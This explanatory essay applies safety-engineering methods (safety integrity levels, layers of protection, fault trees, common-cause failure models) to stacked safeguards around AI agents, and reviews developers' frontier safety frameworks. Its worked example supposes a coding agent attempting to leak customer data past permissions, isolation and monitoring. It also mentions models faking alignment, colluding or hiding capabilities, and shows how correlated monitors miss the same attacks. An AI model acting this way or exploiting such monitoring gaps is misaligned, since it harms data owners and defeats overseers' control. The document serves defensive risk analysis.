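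Engineers also measure equipment failures and human mistakes differently. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* explains that a gauge can break at any time, so engineers give it a failure rate per year, whereas a person can only make a mistake while doing a task, so engineers use a probability per task. An AI agent, like a person, makes mistakes while doing tasks. If it attempts something harmful in one task out of 500, doubling its workload will probably double the number of attempts, and a safety case written for the smaller workload will be out of date.

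### Safety integrity levels

The process industries, railways and makers of industrial machinery use standards based on IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems that depend on electronics or software. IEC 61508 grades each safety function, a single protective action such as opening a valve when the pressure gets too high. The grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs), run from 1 to 4.

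The IEC (2022), the standards body that publishes IEC 61508, gives an example. Without a safety function, an accident that kills one person would happen about once in ten years. A safety function with a risk reduction of 80 would make it about once in 800 years. The accident would be just as bad, only rarer. A reduction of 80 belongs to SIL 1, because each level covers a factor of ten:

| Level | Risk reduction | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Hardware failures it must tolerate |
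|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0, or 1 with frequent demands |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 2 |

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safeguard does not work when it is needed, and it is the inverse of the risk reduction. Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* that this measure applies to functions with less than one demand a year on average. For functions with more frequent demands, engineers use the number of dangerous failures per hour.

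The last column, from a poster by the equipment maker PR electronics, shows one of the standard's ways of setting a minimum amount of redundancy. A more severe harm leads to a higher level, which can require spare hardware no matter how reliable each part is. The designer therefore has to meet both a reliability target and a separate minimum for failure tolerance.

A level also determines how much care the designers must take over software, procedures and testing, because the probability doesn't capture every kind of failure, such as a reliable valve specified for the wrong pressure. The IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems. In 44% of them the primary cause was a mistake in the specification, and more than 60% of the failures were built in before the system entered service.

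A single safety function can also credibly reduce risk only so far. Lundteigen reports that engineers regard a probability of failure below 0.00001 as unrealistic, and that some industries exclude SIL 4 because they don't believe they could build and operate such a function. A developer who claims that an AI monitor misses only one attempt in a million should expect the same disbelief. If the harm is severe enough, the developer can credibly reach the target only by adding more layers.

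### Layers of protection

Layer of protection analysis, the process industries' usual method for step 6, combines the layers in one formula:

**harm frequency = frequency of initiating events × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ**

Each of the *n* layers has a probability of failure on demand (PFD). The PFDs are multiplied because harm occurs only when every layer fails on the same occasion. Multiplying them assumes that the layers fail independently, which is a strong assumption for AI.

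Suppose an agent running all year attempts a harmful action ten times, or about once every 1,000 hours, and each layer fails one time in ten. Under aviation's limits, the formula would require no layers for a minor harm, two for a major one, four for a hazardous one and six for a catastrophic one. A layer that failed only one time in 100 could replace two of these layers.

Analysts can't count every helpful measure as a layer. Under the fuel-storage guidance, if a plant's control system causes the initiating event, a simple analysis gives no credit to an alarm on the same system unless the two are completely independent. In the simplest approach to human error, if an operator's mistake starts the accident, the analyst assumes that the same operator will also respond wrongly to the alarm. For the same reason, an agent that reviews its own plan before carrying it out should get no credit for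 the review.

### A coding agent worked in full

Consider a company that uses a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software. All the numbers here are illustrative.

The harm is that the agent copies customers' data to a computer outside the company. The company puts this in a severity class with a tolerable frequency of 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years. The agent does 5,000 tasks a year and attempts this harmful unauthorised action in one task out of 500, which makes ten attempts a year. The safeguards therefore have to reduce the risk by a factor of 10 ÷ 0.001, or 10,000. There are three:

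- **Permissions** keep the agent's account away from customer data. They fail on demand with probability 0.1.
- **Network isolation** blocks connections to outside computers. It fails with probability 0.01.
- **Live monitoring**, which includes the person who responds to an alert, stops the transfer before any data leaves. It fails with probability 0.1.

Permissions let through one of the ten attempts each year, isolation lets through one in 100 of those, and monitoring misses one in ten of the attempts that get past isolation. If the layers are independent, the frequency of harm is 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year, which just meets the target.

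The stack has no margin, however, so an eleventh attempt each year would miss the target. If each layer failed twice as often as the company believes, the harm would be eight times as frequent. Even at a rate of one leak in 1,000 years per company, 1,000 companies running the same stack would together have about one leak a year.

The company also has to check that its probabilities fit the way each layer fails. IEC 61508 uses a probability of failure on demand only for systems needed at most once a year, and ten attempts a year is well above that limit. The formula still works for a monitor that misjudges one attempt in ten, because the monitor judges each attempt afresh. A network barrier, however, may break and stay broken until somebody notices. With ten attempts a year, the next attempt will come about five weeks later on average, probably before an annual test finds the fault. For such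 a barrier, the company should estimate how often it breaks.

#### Fault trees and cut sets

A fault tree is a diagram of what has to go wrong for a harm to occur. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 to analyse the launch controls of a nuclear missile. The analyst puts the harm at the top and works down through its causes, joining them with two main kinds of gate. The event above an AND gate occurs only if everything below the gate happens, while an OR gate requires only one of the things below it.

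In the example, the leak sits above an AND gate with four inputs: an attempt by the agent and the failure of each of the three layers. Monitoring can fail in two ways, so that failure has an OR gate beneath it. Suppose the detector misses 6% of attempts, and in another 4% it raises an alert but the responder acts too late.

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the harm. If any item is taken away, the harm no longer follows. This tree has two, counting the attempt itself as an item:

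- an attempt, a permissions failure, an isolation failure and a missed detection, which occur together 0.0006 times a year;
- an attempt, a permissions failure, an isolation failure and a late response, which occur together 0.0004 times a year.

The two frequencies add up to the same 0.001. Listing them separately shows where an improvement would help. A responder who was never late would reduce the total only to 0.0006, because the detector would still miss as much as before. Each cut set contains three failures after the attempt, so the stack has a failure tolerance of two, meaning that it still prevents the leak after any two failures. A cause that disabled two layers at once would create a shorter cut set.

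#### Removing a layer

The table shows what happens when the company removes each layer in turn and compares the results with a single barrier that fails once in 10,000 attempts. The last column applies the minimum case from the previous section, in which the agent misbehaves and one more layer fails.

| Stack | Harm per year | Frequency target of 0.001 | Attempt plus one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
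| All three layers | 0.001 | Just met | Survives |
| Without permissions | 0.01 | Missed by a factor of 10 | Survives |
| Without isolation | 0.1 | Missed by a factor of 100 | Survives |
| Without monitoring | 0.01 | Missed by a factor of 10 | Survives |
| One barrier that fails once in 10,000 attempts | 0.001 | Just met | Does not survive |

The frequency target and the failure-tolerance rule give different results in the last four rows. Without isolation, the company still has two layers and satisfies the rule, but it would leak its customers' data about once a decade. The rule doesn't reflect this because it only counts layers. With the single barrier, the company meets the frequency target exactly, but that result depends on one estimate. If the barrier actually fails once in 1,000 attempts, the leak will happen ten times as often as the company can tolerate, and there is no other layer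 to stop it.

For a severe harm, an AI company should meet both the frequency target and the failure-tolerance rule. The target prevents it from relying on many weak safeguards, and the rule limits the damage when an estimate is wrong. The company can also use the target to weigh the risk of maintenance. Turning off monitoring for one week a year would raise the annual frequency by about a sixth, whereas turning off isolation for the same week would almost triple it. The company could postpone maintenance on monitoring to a quiet period, but it should probably stop the agent during maintenance on isolation.

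### How AI developers scale their safeguards

AI developers also require stronger safeguards against greater danger, but they mostly measure the danger by what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes a two-stage process. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a chemical or biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

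OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out two such thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, so OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. A model with Critical capability could create unprecedented new routes, so OpenAI also requires sufficient safeguards during development. The higher level therefore extends the period the safeguards must cover, but it doesn't specify how many failures they must survive. A group of OpenAI's safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

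Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, used a scale of AI Safety Levels. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that the policy described detailed safeguards for level 2 but mostly stated required outcomes for level 3. For example, level 3 safeguards had to make it highly unlikely that people with realistic resources could consistently get the model's help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic had not yet defined security or deployment thresholds for level 4. It released version 3 of the policy in February 2026.

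The version of Google DeepMind's framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed matched "critical capability levels" to published grades of computer security. These grades make the requirement for protecting a model from theft fairly concrete. For misalignment, where the model itself is the initiating event, the company called its levels exploratory and explicitly attached no acceptance criteria to them.

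European rules push developers to be more explicit about the risks they accept. A company can demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act by signing its code of practice and giving the EU AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary for the code, defines three tiers of capability for each of three risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. In the second tier for cyberattacks, a model gives small organisations a substantial advantage by removing bottlenecks, for instance by automating whole operations. In the third, a model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

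To decide whether a residual risk is acceptable, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the harm and adds a safety margin. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it may treat the model as if it has. It records why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification, which is close to what a safety case does. But the document gives no tolerable frequency that an outsider could use to check the decision to accept a risk, and even deciding whether a model has reached a threshold is partly a "holistic judgment".

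OpenAI's two frameworks set different thresholds for severe harm. Stelling and colleagues quote the *Preparedness Framework* as setting it at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that its definitions may differ because the documents serve different purposes. An accident that killed 500 people would count as severe under the second framework but not the first. In aviation, a failure that killed two people would be classed as catastrophic.

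Capability is an imperfect substitute for severity because the harm also depends on where a model is deployed. The coding agent in the example could leak customer data only because the company stored such data where the agent might reach it. The same model could do much less harm on a computer that held only a public website, and much more at a company that controls water supplies. A capability threshold would treat all three deployments alike. Developers can use a threshold to decide when a safety case is necessary, but in the safety case they have to assign a severity class to the particular deployment.

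### Twelve frameworks compared

Stelling and her colleagues, then all at SaferAI, an organisation that evaluates AI risk management, examined the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The researchers scored each company from 0 to 100% on every criterion, with quotations and reasons, and two of them checked the scores for consistency.

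| Developer | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The median overall score was 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion would have reached 54%, so much of the shortfall came from not doing things that at least one competitor already did. The same company would have scored only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which suggests that nobody in the industry had worked out how to do them.

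The weakest point in that group was step 3 of the analysis. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. Several came close on severity, such as xAI, which set its misuse threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but none stated what probability of such a harm it would accept. Without that probability, nobody can calculate how much the safeguards need to reduce the risk. The companies also set no measurable standard for their safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get past them.

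Some companies also left room to relax their standards if a competitor relaxed its own. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without them, since its contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI has a comparable clause, but says it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, can't justify a less reliable rudder by pointing to a rival's crash record. The clauses are understandable under competition, but they make the level of risk a company accepts depend on the least careful developer.

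The scores measure written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this. A company may do more or less than it publishes. xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without the evaluation report it had promised. The scoring also involves judgement, and it gives a company credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. These limits have little effect on the finding about probabilities, because it is easy to check whether a document contains a probability.

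### When nobody can defend a frequency

Developers have a reasonable excuse for leaving out those probabilities. The worked example's figure of ten attempts a year was invented, and a real company would struggle to find a better one. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries improved gradually by learning from accidents. An AI accident could be irreversible or global, leaving no chance to learn from it. Models can gain abilities unpredictably, and an advanced model might conceal what it can do. Severity is no easier to estimate than frequency. If the worst possible outcome is losing control of many powerful systems, it is unclear how many deaths the analysis should assume, and any tolerable frequency would have to be extraordinarily low.

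One partial answer is to assume that the initiating event happens. In the coding example, the company can stage leak attempts and measure how many get through each layer. It then doesn't need to estimate how often the agent will attempt a leak, which is the most speculative number in the analysis. However, staged attempts may not resemble real ones.

Regulators also require safeguards against failures whose frequency they can't estimate. Aircraft need slides and emergency lighting for evacuations, but the FAA accepts that no one can calculate the probability of the failures that matter, because an evacuation can start in too many ways. It exempts this equipment from the frequency limits and instead requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability. The severity of the harm is enough to justify these requirements, since people could die if they can't leave a burning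 aircraft.

AI developers could use severity in the same way to set a minimum number of layers. One possible scale, which assumes that the model has already misbehaved, is:

| Worst credible harm | Minimum protection |
|---|---|
| Limited and easy to reverse, such as a deleted draft | One layer |
| Serious but bounded, such as a leak of one company's customer data | Two layers, so that either can fail |
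| Many deaths, or damage on a large scale that nobody can reverse | Three layers, so that any two can fail |

The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but a reviewer can apply them without estimating how often failures happen. The top class also needs no upper limit. For example, aviation's catastrophic class begins at two deaths and covers the loss of a small business jet as well as the loss of an airliner with 500 people aboard.

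The comparison with aviation works less well for the largest harms, because an airliner holds a limited number of people. Nothing comparable limits the damage from a model that can copy itself or attack thousands of companies at once, and three layers that are adequate against 100 deaths may be far too few against a million. The best response is often to make the harm smaller. The FAA's rule for brakes does this by ensuring that a single failure can at most double the aircraft's braking distance, so the FAA doesn't require an analysis of every situation in which that failure might occur. A company can likewise limit an agent to 100 customer records a day, or give it a spending limit that it can't change. If the limit holds, it caps the daily harm even though nobody can predict what the agent will try. The limit is then itself a safeguard, and the safety case has to show what happens if it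 fails.

A minimum number of layers also doesn't ensure that each layer is effective. Three layers that each fail independently half the time would let through one attempt in eight. A developer should therefore have to show that each layer can stop most attempts on its own, which is much easier to test than a claim of one failure in 10,000. If the worst credible harm has no limit and the developer can't impose one, meeting the minimum should not be enough to justify deployment.

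## When several safeguards fail together

The company calculated the chance of a leak by the coding agent by multiplying three failure probabilities, which gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently. Two failures are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Monitoring misses one attempt in ten overall. For the multiplication to be valid, it must also miss one in ten of the attempts that have already got past the permissions and the network isolation. But those attempts may be unusually well disguised. If monitoring misses half of them, leaks will happen five times as often as the company calculated, even though it measured every layer correctly.

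For any two layers, A and B, the general rule is:

**P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)**

An analyst can replace the last factor with B's ordinary failure probability only when the failures are independent. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the safeguards fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, that happens one time in ten, the same as with a single safeguard, so the other nine add no protection.

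Real stacks lie somewhere between these extremes. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one shared cause makes two or more safeguards fail. They have two main ways of modelling how often safeguards fail together.

### The beta-factor model

The simpler model uses one number, beta (β), for the fraction of a layer's failures that come from a cause that also disables the other layers. If two layers each have a probability *p* of failing on demand, then approximately:

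**P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²**

The term βp covers the shared causes. The squared term covers the occasions when both layers happen to fail for separate reasons.

Suppose two layers each fail once in 100 demands, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause that makes both fail. The probability that both fail from a shared cause is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the probability that both fail separately is 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, roughly eleven times the 0.0001 it would be if all failures were independent.

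In this model, adding more of the same safeguard also soon stops helping. A third layer with the same shared causes would reduce the total by about 7%, from 0.00108 to 0.00100. If the layers were independent, the third would make a complete failure 100 times rarer. Halving β would cut the two-layer total almost in half.

Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from failure records, or by scoring how well a design separates the parts. AI developers have no comparable records, so the value of one tenth in this example is only an illustration. The model is also crude, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every layer.

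### Why separately built systems fail on the same inputs

Safeguards can fail together even when nothing connects them. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that this can happen simply because some inputs are harder than others.

Suppose two teams build filters without any contact. On the hardest 10% of inputs, each filter fails with probability 0.1, independently of the other. Neither ever fails on the rest. Each filter then fails on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of all inputs, and both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of them. That is ten times the 0.0001 we would expect if their failures were independent across all inputs. Joint failures are more frequent because one filter fails only when the input is hard, and on a hard input the probability that the other fails is 0.1 rather than 0.01.

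Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the result for a model that produces flawed code and a tester that may miss the flaws. The same formula applies to any two layers:

**P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance**

The covariance measures whether the inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. In the example, it is 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009, so it accounts for nine-tenths of the double failures. Unlike in the beta-factor example, a third filter would still help, but it would make a complete failure only 10 times rarer instead of 100 times.

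Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to systems built by different methods, which may struggle with different inputs. In every row of this table, each filter still fails on 1% of inputs overall:

| Inputs that are hard for the second filter | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| The same 10% as for the first | 0.001 |
| An unrelated 10%, so that 1% of inputs are hard for both | 0.0001 |
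| A different 10%, with no overlap | 0 |

Safeguards that are deliberately designed to work differently can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, a filter that reads an agent's messages may struggle with an unusual language, while a limit on how much data the agent can send works the same way in every language. Designers who want two layers to back each other up learn more by asking what is hard for each layer than by asking who built it.

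### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The best-known test of these ideas concerned N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and a computer takes the majority answer. The method's promised reliability depended on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 separately written versions.

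*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the design of Knight and Leveson's experiment. Students at two universities wrote programs in Pascal without communicating. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and the researchers then ran every version on the same million random cases. They counted a failure if any of the program's 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program. The versions failed together so much more often than independence predicted that Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent failures with 99% confidence. Later work by the same team found that a few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused most of the joint failures.

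Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original claim was narrow, and the engineer Jack Ganssle quotes its opening words, "For the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment". An experiment with one problem and 27 students can't establish how often software versions fail together in general. Nor did it show that a second version is worthless. Ron and colleagues note that later research found useful gains from multiple versions even when they didn't fail independently. The experiment does show that having separate authors is not sufficient evidence that versions fail independently, and a safety case would most likely cite separate authors as evidence of exactly that.

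Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. They also thought the informal arguments for independence were too weak for it to be taken as an axiom. A developer who multiplies several small probabilities to reach one in a billion therefore relies on an assumption that nobody can check at that level.

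### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to 23 models, running in five coding tools, and asked each model for one version in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran a million random inputs. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 115 cases, but this happened in 429. Among the 13 Pascal versions alone, the researchers found 419 such cases, when independent failures would have produced fewer than three.

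Much of the overlap came from one geometrical mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can contain them when the triangle is long and thin. Programs written by different companies' tools, in all three languages, failed on the parts of the specification where agents made this mistake.

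Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. However, one version had failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the individual failures. The other 47 averaged about 173 each, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that one version. Voting is good at removing a mistake that only one version makes, but it can't correct one that most of the versions share.

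*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result in a broader study. The researchers collected programs for 224 problems from twelve models, kept those that passed three basic tests, and combined them in groups of five. Voting raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91. That was only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell to 24% when one model wrote all five programs. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The researchers also inspected about 650 faulty programs and found that failures that looked different often had the same root cause.

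The programs' failures were even more alike on edge cases, such as inputs at the maximum permitted size. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain, and on edge cases 72% did. This is a problem for oversight, because safeguards matter most in unusual situations. A developer who measures how often two monitors miss the same routine misbehaviour will probably underestimate how often they miss the same rare attack.

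### How alike language models' mistakes are

Models also make similar mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models on harder questions with up to ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when different companies had built them on different architectures.

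These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they are not values of β. A safety case depends on how often both are wrong together. If monitors only label actions as harmful or harmless, any two that miss the same attack have given the same wrong answer.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) came closer to measuring what a safety case needs. Its index combines how often two models fail together with how often they choose the same wrong answer, and adjusts for wrong answers that all models tend to choose. A score of zero means the models' failures overlap no more than expected by chance, and one is the maximum. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, the index averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.086 for the most dissimilar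 pairs. Choosing dissimilar models was thus associated with about half as much correlated failure, but some remained.

The researchers measured similarity by compressing two models' answers together, since texts with common patterns compress to a smaller size. Comparing the answers by meaning didn't help on its own, because pairs with very different answers had almost the same index as pairs with similar ones. A developer therefore shouldn't choose a second monitor just because it seems to express different opinions.

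Similarity also affects models that judge other models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models marked the answers of 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models that made the same mistakes as they did, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, where the researchers could check the answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

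Judging exam answers is easier to study than catching an agent doing something dangerous, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they showed correlation, not causation. The mechanism should still carry over to monitoring, because a judge that shares a model's mistaken belief is unlikely to flag errors that follow from it.

When Goel and colleagues compared 130 models, they too found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. Nogueira and colleagues found roughly the opposite for code, where the strongest models had the most distinctive failures. Both results may be right, since one concerns answers to exam questions and the other which tests a program fails. A developer can't assume that newer models will make oversight more or less independent, and has to measure the specific pair of models on the specific task.

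How a stack combines its models also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote can't use that, because nobody knows in advance which model will be right. A monitoring system can instead raise an alert whenever any model flags an action, but this produces more false alarms. If each of 15 monitors wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions, the system could flag up to 15% of them.

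### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

The evidence so far concerns models doing similar jobs. Dung and Mai asked whether different ways of aligning a model would fail under the same conditions. They took seven techniques and seven failure modes, by which they mean conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. These were:

- developers being unwilling to pay for safety, in money or in performance;
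- extreme or sudden gains in capability;
- models that pretend early in training to be aligned;
- AI systems that collude;
- narrow training that unexpectedly makes a model misbehave more widely;
- tasks that are about as hard to evaluate as to perform;
- alignment training that generalises dangerously to new situations.

The table counts how many of the seven affect each technique:

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes |
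|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards what they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
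| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, which then learn from the combined result | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation fit most easily into current training, but five failure modes affect all three. Dangerous generalisation affects every technique except Scientist AI. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since dangerous generalisation is the only failure mode that clearly affects both. But nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

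The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. The entries in their table are reasoned judgements without probabilities, so two techniques with the same failure mode might still seldom fail together. Some judgements are also unsettled. For example, the table doesn't count deception and collusion as failure modes of iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai allow in the text that AIs working on separate subtasks may deceive and collude. The paper deliberately leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, so it compares methods within one layer of the oversight stack and can't show whether a monitor would fail along with them. Still, the failure modes overlap enough that a safety case should treat several techniques from the usual training process as one layer.

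### Causes that layers have in common

A reviewer looking for common-cause failures can start with what the layers depend on:

| Shared cause | What it can weaken | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Alignment, AI filters and AI monitors | The agent and its reviewer both mistake a harmful action for a routine one |
| Training data | The same layers, even in models from different companies | Every model has learned the same insecure habit from public code |
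| Configuration service | Permissions, containment and monitoring | One wrong template opens the network and stops the logs |
| Staff | Any layer that the same people design, set up or operate | A team believes an attack is impossible, so it builds neither a barrier nor an alarm for it |
| Outside evaluator | The evidence for every layer it tests | One flawed test makes two weak layers look strong |

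Buying models from two suppliers doesn't remove the problem of common training data. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine leading models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable to attack, and the models made broadly the same errors. Someone who planted misleading material in public data could also affect the models that write, defend and test code. Ghanem adds that nobody has yet measured whether all three roles fail together, although studies of two roles at a time suggest that they would.

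Outside evaluators are easy to overlook as a source of shared failures because they don't operate any of the safeguards. For example, three AI companies might hire the same contractor to test their models' hacking abilities, and the contractor might build every test environment from one template. If the template wrongly allows connections to real computers, each company may report a breach. These would look like three separate incidents even though one mistake caused them all. The companies also can't use one another's clean results as independent confirmation, because a flaw in the contractor's method would affect every result.

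Failures can also spread from one layer to another. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) describes such cascading failures in AI systems and recommends mapping the dependencies between layers and placing checks where an error could pass from one to the next. The agent that misread an instruction and turned off security alerts caused a small cascade, which a well-placed check could have stopped. When both layers depend on the same faulty setting, a check between them would not help. The nuclear definition of a single failure covers both cases, but they need different remedies.

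### The coding agent with a shared configuration fault

With independent layers, the coding agent's ten attempts a year lead to 0.001 leaks, exactly the tolerable frequency.

Now suppose that the same configuration service controls the permissions and the isolation, and that a wrong setting disables both at once with probability 0.005. That could mean that the wrong setting is present for about 44 hours a year. During those hours, only monitoring, which misses one attempt in ten, can stop a leak. The expected frequency from this path alone is:

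**10 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.005 leaks a year**

This is five times the allowed total. Adding the original path brings the frequency to about 0.006 a year, or one leak in 167 years instead of one in 1,000.

Testing each layer separately might not reveal the problem. The failure rates the company measured could already include the shared fault, so isolation would still fail once in 100 attempts and permissions once in ten. But permissions would also fail in about half of the cases where isolation failed. There would be about 0.0055 leaks a year, even though none of the three measured probabilities had changed.

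The configuration fault also creates shorter minimal cut sets. Previously, three failures had to follow the attempt. Now the configuration fault plus either a missed detection or a late response is enough, so the stack's failure tolerance has fallen from two to one. Because monitoring remains, the stack still survives an attempt plus any single failure. A company that checked only for this would not notice how much the risk had grown.

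The next table shows the effect of some possible improvements:

| Change to the stack with the shared fault | Leaks per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.006 |
| Make isolation ten times as reliable, apart from the shared fault | 0.0051 |
| Make monitoring ten times as reliable | 0.0006 |
| Configure permissions and isolation separately, removing the shared fault | 0.001 |

Improving isolation would achieve almost nothing here, even though isolation is an important barrier. Better monitoring would work because it protects against both paths, but making an AI monitor ten times as reliable is a research problem. The company should start by separating the two configuration systems, which is ordinary engineering.

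### What the remedies cost

Using different models is the most obvious way to reduce shared mistakes, and the results of Nogueira and colleagues suggest that it helps. But it is expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the traditional cost of writing N versions of a program at about N times the cost of one. Language models have made writing extra programs much cheaper, but a second AI monitor has to run all the time. OpenAI put the overhead of its monitoring at roughly 20% of the compute being checked, so a second full system would raise the overhead to about 40%. Using another company's model may also mean sharing confidential records with that company.

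A monitor built on a different model may also be worse at catching leaks. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a reviewer misses the agent's own flaws with how often it misses flaws that someone else planted. Suppose a monitor from the agent's model family misses 10% of staged leaks but 30% of the agent's own. The ratio is three, so the coding agent's leaks would get past the monitor three times as often as the staged tests suggested. A weaker monitor from an unrelated family might miss 40% of both. Its failures would be independent of the agent's, but the company should still prefer the monitor that misses 30%. The ratio may be high partly because planted flaws are easier to find, so the staged cases need to be realistic.

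Safeguards without AI offer a more fundamental kind of diversity. A cap on outgoing data applies even when an agent argues that a transfer is harmless, and a model's mistaken beliefs don't affect it. Ghanem accepts that fixed rules, program-analysis tools and mathematical proofs can restore independence, but only for the kinds of fault they cover. A cap of 100 records a day won't stop an agent from sending 100 records it shouldn't. Strict rules also block legitimate work, and each exception staff add weakens them. Someone has to configure these safeguards too, which is how the coding company lost two of them at once.

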